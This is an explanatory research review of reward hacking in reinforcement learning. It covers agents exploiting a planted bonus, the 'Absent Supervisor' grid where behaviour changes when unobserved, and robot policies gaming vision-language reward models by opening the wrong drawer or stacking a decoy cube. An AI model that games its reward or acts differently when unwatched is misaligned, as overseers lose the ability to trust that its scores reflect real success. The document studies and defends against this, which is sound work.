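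TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, exploited the bonus in all three tasks. The paper reports averages over ten runs per task and doesn't count the runs in which TD3 found the flaw. With the arm, TD3 typically found the region only when a target lay inside it, because the ordinary reward then led the tip there and held it in place. After that, TD3 found the bonus consistently. The legged robot also ended up running worse than one trained on the true reward, perhaps because hard footfalls make the gait unstable.

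### Checking an experience before learning from it

Algorithms like TD3 store each experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) and train on random samples from this store. Modification-Considering Value Learning, or MCVL, adds a check before anything enters the store:

1. A reward model, trained on earlier experiences, predicts the reward. If the prediction is close to the observed reward, MCVL stores the experience.
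2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps (10,000 in the robot tasks), one with the new experience and one without.
3. It runs both copies in the simulator and scores them with the current reward model and critic.
4. It stores the experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

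The score of a run of n steps is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward model's prediction and Q is the critic's estimate of all the reward after step n. This puts into practice the rule, described in the previous section, that an agent should judge future plans by its current reward function.

When the arm first earns the bonus of 50, the reward model has been trained only on small penalties, so the bonus is far from its prediction and triggers a check. The copy that trains on the bonus learns to go to the hidden region wherever the target is. The reward model doesn't include the bonus, so it gives this copy a low score for being far from the target, and MCVL discards the experience.

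In a small grid, MCVL avoided exploitation when it trained each copy for 500 steps, but a version that compared the policy before and after each update did not reliably do so. One update hardly changes the policy, and by the time the behaviour shifts, the critic and the reward model have learned to value the bonus. Discarding every surprising reward also worked less well than MCVL, because some surprising rewards are useful. In a variant of the grid where an unexpected reward of 5 did not conflict with the task, MCVL accepted it and learned the best policy.

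In all three robot tasks, MCVL's average true performance was comparable to that of agents trained on the true reward. However, two of the ten runs with the legged robot and one of the ten with the running robot ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. The extra computation lengthened training from 75 to 135 minutes for the arm, from 68 to 206 for the legged robot and from 65 to 272 for the running robot.

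But a much simpler remedy did nearly as well. The researchers trained a reward model on the agent's early random movements, froze it, and then used its predictions in place of the observed reward, with no check. On average, this matched training on the true reward in all three robot tasks and in two of four grids. The model's training data did not include the bonus, so the agent could not learn to pursue it. In one run with the legged robot, however, the policy exploited the frozen model's errors, and its true performance collapsed.

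The clearest evidence for the check comes from a grid called Absent Supervisor. The shortest route in this grid crosses a cell that the agent should avoid, but the agent is penalized for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. With the frozen reward model, nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward, while MCVL did as well as training on the true reward. The robot tasks are weaker evidence for the check, since keeping the bonus out of the reward model was usually enough on its own.

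### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another remedy penalises the agent for behaving differently from a policy that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures the difference by comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. In all the environments tested, this gave better true performance than comparing only action probabilities.

Opryshko and colleagues argue that such a penalty can also rule out improvements. An invented example shows how:

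| Policy | Observed reward | Distance from the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 40 | 0 |
| Good | 60 | 2 |
| Exploiting | 90 | 3 |

If the penalty is λ times the distance, the good policy beats the trusted one only when λ is below 10 and beats the exploiting one only when λ is above 30, so no value of λ lets it beat both. If the exploiting policy were at a distance of 6, the good policy would beat both for any λ between 7.5 and 10.

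The researchers checked four grids for values of λ that would rank the good policy first. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, they found none in any of ten runs. In tomato watering, they found one in at most 30% of runs, depending on how they measured distance and made the policies random, and in Absent Supervisor they found one in 40% to 100% of runs. They calculated this on finished policies, and did not train agents with the rival method or make this comparison on the robots.

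### What the check has to know beforehand

MCVL compares its two copies by running them, so it must predict what their actions will lead to. Opryshko and colleagues used the simulator itself for this in nearly all their experiments, and a learned model worked in the one simple grid where they tried it. In tomato watering, MCVL prevented exploitation only when the predictions tracked which tomatoes were really watered. If the model predicts what the agent will see, the bucket makes the garden look full of watered tomatoes, and the reward model scores it highly. The check therefore needs the privileged state, or an accurate belief about it, which an agent that relies on a camera may not have.

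The paper's guarantee has a similar condition. If the score of every relevant policy is within ε of its true value, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. With the arm's settings (γ = 0.99 and n = 50), if the reward model is off by up to 0.1 and the critic by up to 2, ε is about 5.2, so the guarantee covers only losses above 10.3. Both errors are measured against the true reward, which nobody can measure outside a constructed experiment.

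MCVL also needs a first batch of experiences that contains no exploitation. In a grid where the agent should push a box upwards, MCVL did no better than the standard algorithm without such a batch. When it first trained for 300 steps in a version of the grid without the flaw, every run avoided exploitation. The researchers needed versions like this for all four grids, because an agent moving at random in the original grids soon finds the flaw.

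For the robots, the researchers used random movements in the flawed environment itself, with 30,000 steps for the arm and 100,000 for each of the others. This works because random movement is unlikely to meet the conditions they chose, which were high speed together with a hard footfall, or the arm's tip staying in one small region for 15 steps.

A camera may be much easier to fool by accident. The arm's 30,000 random steps make up 600 attempts of 50 steps each. If the block robot covers its lens once in a thousand attempts, as assumed earlier, it has about a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 600 attempts. The reward model could then learn from the start that a covered lens means success, and MCVL would preserve that mistake along with everything else the model had learned.

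## Robot experiments on how well policies learn from images instead of state

Researchers deliberately built the flaw into the reward in the small simulated worlds, but the flaws in the visual reward models used on robots are unintended. In a simulator, researchers can measure how much these flaws impair learning. They can train one policy on the simulator's own record of success and another on a reward computed from images, with the same task and learning algorithm, and compare how often each succeeds. Both policies can act on camera images, so that only the reward differs. On a physical robot, a person usually judges each attempt instead.

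### From pictures to a number

The simplest method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from an image or a sentence. CLIP's training gives similar embeddings to images and captions that belong together. The reward can therefore be the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding u and the sentence's embedding v:

reward = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Rocamonde and colleagues also gave CLIP the neutral sentence "a humanoid robot" as a baseline, so that the reward could depend mainly on what distinguishes a kneeling robot from any other.

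Such similarities have no natural scale. RoboCLIP, a related method, compares a video of the robot's attempt with a video of a successful demonstration. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that RoboCLIP's raw scores for successful videos of the same task could differ up to a thousandfold.

A success classifier avoids this problem because it outputs only 1 or 0. Gumbsch and colleagues built one from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. It receives the written instruction and five frames from an attempt, and outputs 1 if the task looks complete.

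Other models also score partial success. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models that score a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction has changed, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the final scene meets every requirement.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model that outputs progress between 0 and 1 after every frame. For frame t of a successful video with T frames, the training target is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames counts as half done. This target measures elapsed time, which is only a rough guide to how much of the work is finished. The model also estimates at each frame whether the task is complete. Given two videos, it estimates which shows the better attempt.

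### What CLIP could teach a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses and had people judge videos of the trained humanoid. To count as kneeling, for example, it had to keep its balance with both knees on the floor. The humanoid learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits. It put its hands on its hips only some of the time, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. It learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model they tried, and even that model needed the realistic colours described earlier.

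The experiment showed that a reward from images can be enough to learn a task. Because most of these poses had no state-based reward to compare with, it did not show how much faster or better the humanoid would have learned from an exact, state-based reward.

### Learned rewards compared with a simulator's record

Lee and colleagues made this comparison on three simulated robot-arm tasks from Robomimic. They labelled videos with the simulator's reward and trained a vision-language model to predict the labels. Then they used its predictions to improve a diffusion policy, which gradually turns random noise into actions. Their algorithm, DSRL, leaves that policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed it.

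Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's exact record of success. It made little difference whether the model predicted progress on a continuous scale or in five levels. Policies trained on predicted success or failure did much worse. One possible reason is that rating a near miss one level too high on the five-level scale adds only a quarter of the reward range, while misclassifying it as a success gives the full reward.

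Reward models that were more accurate on new videos produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the policy's final performance. But the test favoured visual rewards, because the models had trained on exact labels from the same three tasks.

In one experiment, policies learned faster from an image-based reward than from an exact one. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on videos from LIBERO, another robot simulator, and used it to train policies on two LIBERO tasks it had not been trained on. These policies needed a quarter to a half as much practice as policies that received the simulator's exact reward for success. The team had chosen tasks that policies eventually learn almost perfectly from the exact reward, so the experiment compared learning speed.

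However, the exact reward came only on success, while Robometer gave feedback along the way. The benefit of frequent feedback outweighed any harm from Robometer's errors. An exact progress reward computed from object positions would separate the two effects, but both teams compared learned progress rewards only with an exact success signal.

### RoboReward on a physical arm

Outside a simulator, a reward model needs examples of failure, and robot datasets contain few. Lee and colleagues started from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by many kinds of robot, nearly all successful. They turned successes into partial successes or failures by changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a success if the instruction is to do that, a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it is to clean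 the pot. They also cut successful videos short. RoboArena, a set of robot trials that people had scored for progress, supplied real failures.

The resulting dataset had 45,072 scored examples. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on test videos rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels on the five-level scale. On RoboArena's videos alone, the error stayed at about 0.8, so a test on one kind of robot would not have shown the difference.

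The team's benchmark has 2,831 test videos whose scores a person checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.67 levels. GPT-5 mini came second at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.91. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped write and filter the artificial failures. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for RoboReward.

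Lee and colleagues then used DSRL to train a WidowX arm on two tasks, with three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Rewards from RoboReward produced 64% of the improvement that human rewards produced on the monkey task and 88% on the drawer task. Rewards from Gemini produced 7% and 44%. With 20 trials per policy, the 25-point gap between human and RoboReward rewards on the monkey task has a margin of error of about 29 points, so its true size is uncertain. Gemini's much larger shortfalls are harder to attribute to chance. The person gave only success-or-failure rewards, while both models scored progress, so the rewards differed in type as well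 as source.

Gemini scored some videos wrongly. In one, the gripper slipped to the side of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but Gemini gave it 2 out of 5. In a third, the monkey was still hanging in the gripper above the towel, and Gemini again gave 5 out of 5.

When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the videos, it named the objects correctly but got the decisive moments wrong. It described fingers closing around the handle in the first video, ended its description of the second before the grasp, and described the toy being put down in the third. The researchers suggest that the model infers a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. If so, it is likely to make mistakes when an attempt looks almost right, as a half-trained policy's attempts often do.

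### Robometer and the wrong object

Progress is hard to label in failed attempts because it can rise and fall several times. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by training Robometer partly on comparisons, in which it learns to pick the better of two videos. Each pair contains a successful attempt and a failed one, a video that matches the instruction and one that does not, or a video and a copy that runs partly backwards. The training set has more than a million videos from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people.

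To test whether this helped, the team measured how well each model ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on 976 videos from new scenes. The measure was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Robometer scored 0.31 when it trained only on progress, 0.54 with comparisons but no failed attempts, and 0.64 with both comparisons and failed attempts. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50.

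The two models were then each used to train π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on a physical Franka arm. Before this training, π0 succeeded in 20% of attempts. It reached 85% with Robometer after at most 45 minutes of practice, and 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

Liang and colleagues trace the difference to false positives. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The reward model also decided when an attempt was over, so each false positive rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt before the robot could correct it.

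This experiment had no human or exact reward for comparison. But because success cannot exceed 100%, Robometer's errors lowered success by at most 15 percentage points on the first task and 30 on the second.

Robometer's frequent feedback also helped when the robot could not practise. The researchers trained policies for a different arm from a fixed set of recordings, some by experts and some clumsy. On average, its rewards gave 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative, either RoboReward or a reward for success alone. Robometer's rewards worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, at which a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value, so a reward that comes only at the end gives early actions very little credit.

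### A nut that never reaches the peg

False positives can also stop learning altogether. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, using their success classifier's output as the reward at every step. The algorithm starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations and tries to improve on it by reinforcement learning. In five runs, the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

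The classifier's errors on three demonstrations suggest why. The researchers cut each demonstration into clips ending at successive steps and compared the classifier's output with the simulator's record. The classifier output 1 for 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but for only 0.6% of those in which it was. On average, an unfinished step received about nine times as much reward as a finished one. In the earlier noise calculation, this corresponds to a Youden's index J of −0.05, and when J is negative, more training makes the policy worse.

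The team rewarded the robot at every step to make the effect easy to see. In the team's other experiments, the classifier scored only the end of each attempt, so the robot could not collect reward by lingering, but it could still end in a pose that looked like success.

The remedy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* is to rewrite the instruction. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and some misjudged clips, and proposes a new wording. The researchers keep the new wording if it scores higher on

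(share of unfinished clips scored 0) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips scored 1)

In the score, lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point counts as much as raising the share of successes recognised by 100 points. A wording that never gives a reward would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and once the search finds such a wording, it rarely moves on to a better one. The team therefore ran the search ten times per task and kept the best result.

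### Why a false positive costs more than a missed success

The rewritten instructions removed every false positive on the demonstrations, in some cases at a high price in missed successes:

| Task | False positives, before → after | Missed successes, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a can in a container | 26.1% → 0% | 0% → 31.2% | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 66.7% → 93.3% | 0.32 → 0.07 |
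| Place a round nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 99.4% → 85.1% | −0.05 → 0.15 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 100% → 58.7% | 0 → 0.41 |

The new instructions produced better policies for both the can and the square nut, even though J fell on both tasks. If the errors were random, the lower J should have slowed learning. With the original wording, however, the classifier tended to report success as soon as the gripper had picked up the can. The robot can repeat that pose in every attempt, and once it does, the false-positive rate rises above 26%. The robot can't exploit missed successes in a comparable way. At worst, they delay learning or favour ways of finishing that the classifier recognises.

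The delay can still be long. If the classifier missed 93.3% of successes and the robot succeeded in one attempt out of five, it would receive a reward about once in 75 attempts. The true miss rate at the end of an attempt may be lower, because the table also counts clips that end just after the nut has reached the peg, when the gripper may still be touching it. The zeros in the table are optimistic because the researchers measured them on the demonstrations they had used to choose the wording, and a policy in training will reach scenes that no demonstration contains.

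On four tasks from the Meta-World simulator, success peaked at around 60–80% with exact rewards and was much lower with the original instructions. Rewriting the instructions improved on the original results by up to 40%, and came close to the exact reward when the robot had to push a mug under a coffee machine.

In Meta-World, the arm learned almost nothing from RoboReward's scores, and rescaling them did not help. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that a model trained on videos of physical robots transfers poorly to this simulator. The same model produced most of the achievable improvement on the WidowX drawer, so how much learning is lost with a visual reward depends heavily on where people use it.

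On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, a reward based on the rewritten instruction worked about as well as one based on the gripper's position. The reward based on the original wording was about 20% behind after 100 attempts. Each reward was tested in only three training runs. The position-based reward checked the gripper's position, not the lid's, so even "true" success was measured by the robot's sensors.

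Some of the new wordings are strange. One describes a blue stick as red. Another, for closing a box, tells the classifier to output 1 if the gripper has lifted the box off the table. These strange wordings worked about as well as more sensible ones, apparently because they match how the model interprets these particular pictures. But a person cannot tell from such an instruction what the robot will learn, and the researchers warn that the wording may stop working if the camera or lighting changes.

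### The same video under different wording

Rewriting an instruction can repair a reward model's scores, but a rewording that keeps the meaning might also make them worse. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the video fixed and rewording the task. One model gave a video 1 out of 5 when the instruction was to pick a radish and then place it in a pink bowl, but 5 out of 5 when the instruction began "After picking radish".

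Their benchmark has 21,673 rewordings. Three language models checked each one and discarded it if any of them found a change of meaning. In a sample of 210, this caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators had rejected. The researchers then counted how often the same video received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5). These are the shares when the rewording described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse:

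| Model | Videos with both failing and passing scores |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% |
| RoboReward 8B | 11% |
| RoboReward 4B | 9% |

Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more stable. Training on scored robot videos seems to help more. Jeung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty for scoring equivalent wordings differently, which reduced its share of inconsistent scores from 20% to 6%. The smaller RoboReward model reached 9% without that penalty, so much of the improvement may come from the scored videos.

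Instead of training policies, the study had each model pick the best of 20 videos of the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average error, but Claude's picks had an average true score of 3.98, Gemini's 3.22, and random picks 3.16. Stability therefore matters as well as average accuracy, at least for choosing among finished attempts.

When rewards depend on how an instruction is worded, a robot that practises a task under many phrasings gets contradictory rewards for the same behaviour. Using a single phrasing makes the rewards consistent, but their mistakes are consistent too, and a different phrasing might have produced a different policy. Most training experiments use one wording per task, so their results depend partly on luck in the choice of words.

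### The cost of computing the reward

Each visual reward requires a pass through a network with billions of parameters, which Gumbsch and colleagues consider too much computation to repeat at every step on a real robot. Scoring only the end of a 100-step attempt cuts the number of queries by a factor of 100, but it removes the frequent feedback that made Robometer's rewards useful. They reduced computation by about another factor of ten by using five frames and not asking the model for an explanation. Both changes also improved learning, and a model four times as large did not clearly help.

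Rewriting the instruction adds no computation to policy training, but searching for the new wording takes many queries. Three demonstrations of up to 100 steps each give up to 300 clips, and each of the ten searches tries 100 wordings on every clip, so a task can take up to 300,000 queries. Jeung and colleagues also tested averaging the scores of several paraphrases, which takes several queries for every reward. The computation is manageable with a small model. With the 4-billion-parameter Robometer, the Franka arm completed its 10,000 steps of practice in no more than 45 minutes.

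### Failures that a success rate does not count

These training experiments mostly report the share of attempts that succeed, which treats all failures alike. A policy that opens the right drawer in 70% of attempts might stop short of the handle in the other 30%, or it might open the wrong drawer. The difference matters to anyone who uses the robot, and a visual reward model may give a high score for opening the wrong drawer. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that success on a simulated drawer task rose by 13.9 percentage points with the simulator's exact reward, 10.2 with Robometer and 5.9 with RoboReward. With both visual rewards, the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often.

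## Robot experiments on how policies exploit image-based rewards

A robot can earn an image-based reward without doing the task by opening the wrong drawer. It could also stop where it only looks close to its target from the camera's position, hide the decisive part of the scene, or change how the scene looks. To show exploitation, researchers have to train a policy on the reward and find that the failure becomes more common, because a high score for a single failed attempt is only a mistake by the reward model. They also need a control policy trained in the same way on an exact reward, since some failures may become more common under any training.

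| Type | How a failure can look like a success | Evidence from trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | The gripper lines up with the target in the picture but is nearer to the camera or farther away | One student project in simulation |
| Object identity | The robot does the right thing to the wrong object | Controlled experiments in simulation, and trials on a physical robot |
| Occlusion | Something hides the part of the scene that would reveal the failure | An anecdote; no controlled experiment found |
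| Appearance | Colours, textures or the robot's own arm make the picture resemble a success | No controlled experiment found |

### Lining up with the camera

In 2025, three students on a Stanford course trained a simulated arm to move its gripper to a red target. They replaced the environment's reward with a score from Gemma-3, a vision-language model that received a picture of the scene. Their course report was not peer reviewed.

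Before training, the students compared the scores with the real distance between gripper and target. When the gripper and target were side by side in the image, closer positions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.6. When one was behind the other, the correlation was −0.2, so the score was almost useless as a measure of distance.

The researchers then trained the arm and tested it on 100 random targets. In more than 80% of the attempts, the gripper ended up in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight through the target. It came within 0.05 units of the target, the threshold for success, in only 7%. The policy had learned to close the gap in the two directions that the image shows well. Moving along the line of sight hardly changed the score, so training did little to close the gap in depth.

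To fix this, the students rendered half of the practice environments from the front and half from the side. A gripper that stops 20 cm behind the target appears to be at the target from the front, but the side camera shows the gap. The arm cannot choose its camera, so it has to look right from both views, which it does only when it reaches the target. After this change, the corridor disappeared, success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target. The students call this random camera placement, although they used only two views.

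The result is plausible because it follows from the geometry of a flat picture. But it comes from one task, and the students could do only a few runs because each took about 35 hours. The report also gives the success rate as 7% in one place and 0% in another. The students had already solved the task with its ordinary reward, so the 41% suggests that the score had other errors that a second view did not fix.

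### Opening the wrong drawer

A second camera would not help if the robot opened the wrong drawer, because that drawer looks open from every side. Luo and colleagues built CriticHack to study such failures. In their main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the drawer above it starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer opens less than 54 mm and the upper one opens more than 20 mm further. A program reads both positions from the simulator's state, so errors in the reward model cannot affect the count.

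The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, and made little progress in most of the rest.

The team trained copies of this policy by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts per run. One group of runs used Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task was complete, based on eight frames of each attempt. The control runs used the simulator's completion signal, which is the final opening of the middle drawer as a fraction of 54 mm. The task, the starting policy and the algorithm stayed the same. The researchers then tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds:

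| Reward | Runs | Success (percentage points) | Wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The recipe in the last row comes from Robometer's developers. It rewards predicted progress at every step and treats the attempt as finished once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of the successes. Robometer therefore gave false positives on wrong objects, the same fault to which its developers had traced RoboReward's weaker results.

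The difference between Robometer and the control was consistent across runs, including three more of each that the team added later. All eight Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures by at least 7.4 points, while none of the eight control runs increased them by more than 4.1. If the choice of reward made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 6,400 times.

These counts leave out successful attempts in which the robot also opened the upper drawer. The share of all attempts, successful or not, in which it opened that drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the completion signal.

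Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row of this table covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. Because all the reinforcement learning took place in simulation, the trials show that the learned behavior carries over to a real cabinet, but they do not show how a robot would behave if it trained on real images.

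### How a good accuracy score hides the fault

Before using a reward model, researchers usually check that it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

On the 512 test attempts of the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But it was only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures, and 0.914 for successes against all other failures. Only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer, so they had little influence on the total:

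0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. Success also rose during training, so a second common check passed too, even though the robot was learning to open the wrong drawer more often.

To test whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named, the researchers rescored stored attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had correctly opened the top drawer averaged 0.60, lower than the 0.75 for attempts that had opened the middle one. The scores depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the robot was supposed to open.

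Training data may explain this. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover. Successful videos relabelled with a different task, like those in RoboReward's training set, teach a model to tell tasks apart, but to learn that the drawer matters, it needs videos of the right action on the wrong object.

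Luo and colleagues connect their result with a finding in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and others, 2025) that a low training error does not guarantee low regret. The training error is an average over the attempts in the data, and optimising the policy changes which attempts occur. Suppose a reward model is exact except that it gives 1 instead of 0 to one kind of failure, which appears in one training video out of a hundred. Its average error is only 0.01, but a policy that always fails in this way receives the full reward.

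### Which failures become more common

Training made wrong-object failures more common because they scored far above most of the attempts they replaced. They still scored slightly lower than successes on average.

Suppose training maximises the average reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ gives the probability of each possible attempt before training and π gives it afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new policy's attempts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best π, moving a little probability from one attempt to another cannot raise the total. This requires r − β ln(π/π₀) to be the same for every attempt, which gives

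π(attempt) ∝ π₀(attempt) × exp(r/β)

Every attempt keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. If the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share of an outcome, such as opening the wrong drawer, is then

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (average reward of that outcome − average reward of all attempts)/β)

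An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the attempts it replaces. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score has to be compared with the average over all attempts, which was 0.32.

A simplified calculation with β = 0.5 shows the effect. It gives every attempt in a class the class's average score and ignores the spread within each class:

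| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

The policies trained on Robometer ended at about 27%, 25% and 48%. This agreement does not test the rule, because 0.5 is only a convenient choice for β. Luo and colleagues made a stricter calculation from the individual scores, setting β to match the rise in reward during training. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only reweight what the starting policy already does, while real training also produces new behaviour.

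Individual attempts changed as the rule suggests. The researchers also trained a second starting policy that had already been trained on visual rewards. Across five runs with Robometer, of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

### Cubes that compete for the same block

The comparison changes in the second task because two outcomes compete directly. The robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and the scene also contains a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so swapping the cubes would usually make it stack the other one. If training strengthens the preference for a position, stacks of one cube become more common and stacks of the other less common.

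With a decoy of nearly the same red, Robometer gave these average scores to the stacks:

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Stacking either cube scored higher when that cube was in the second position. When the target is in the first position, the robot earns 0.55 for stacking the target and 0.67 for stacking the decoy, so the rule predicts that it will stack the wrong cube more often. When the cubes are swapped, the target earns 0.73 and the decoy 0.52, so the rule predicts no such increase.

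Luo and colleagues recorded these predictions before training. With the target in the first position, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the simulator's record of success eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero even with Robometer's reward. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position again, but the decoy was sometimes blue. Robometer scored blue stacks very low, so the rule predicted that the policy would learn to prefer the target's position overall. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero. Success reached 88% and 84% in the two arrangements without exploitation.

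This experiment also shows that the types of exploitation can overlap. The robot stacked the wrong cube largely because the reward was wrongly higher for cubes taken from the second place, even when the cube was the correct one.

### Stronger optimisation

Given the averages from the drawer task, a much weaker penalty would eventually favour success. In the simplified calculation, wrong-object failures are about 4% at β = 0.01, because they score slightly below successes. But when the penalty is weak, the few highest scores in each class matter more than the averages, and the calculation does not include them.

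Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts by the second starting policy and its trained versions, 13 were wrong-object failures. Rewarding such failures can make them more common. The researchers left the original policy unchanged and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. In one run with Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, while Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. A selector trained on the completion signal reached 54 successes with one wrong-object failure.

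Exploitation occurred in 11 of the 29 settings in these selector experiments, including all five drawer runs with Robometer. Wrong-object failures did not clearly increase in any of the six drawer runs with LIV, an older reward that measures how well the final image matches the instruction.

A scorer can also be exploited without any images or training. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a fixed policy propose several short action sequences at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. The researchers then introduced errors into the simulator, either by adding about 10 cm of noise to the predicted object positions or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

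With an accurate simulator, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%. With the faulty simulators, the share rose only to 47.0%. Adding candidates still helped on average across the 60 test cases, but it did harm in some of them. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% to 10% as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, though with only ten attempts per setting. Adding candidates makes it more likely that the top score belongs to a candidate whose simulated score is too high. A reward computed from the state has the same problem if the state is an estimate.

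### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned their rule into a test that a trainer can run before any reinforcement learning. The trainer runs the starting policy once and sorts its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. The reward model then scores every attempt. If wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with, the test predicts that training will make these failures more common.

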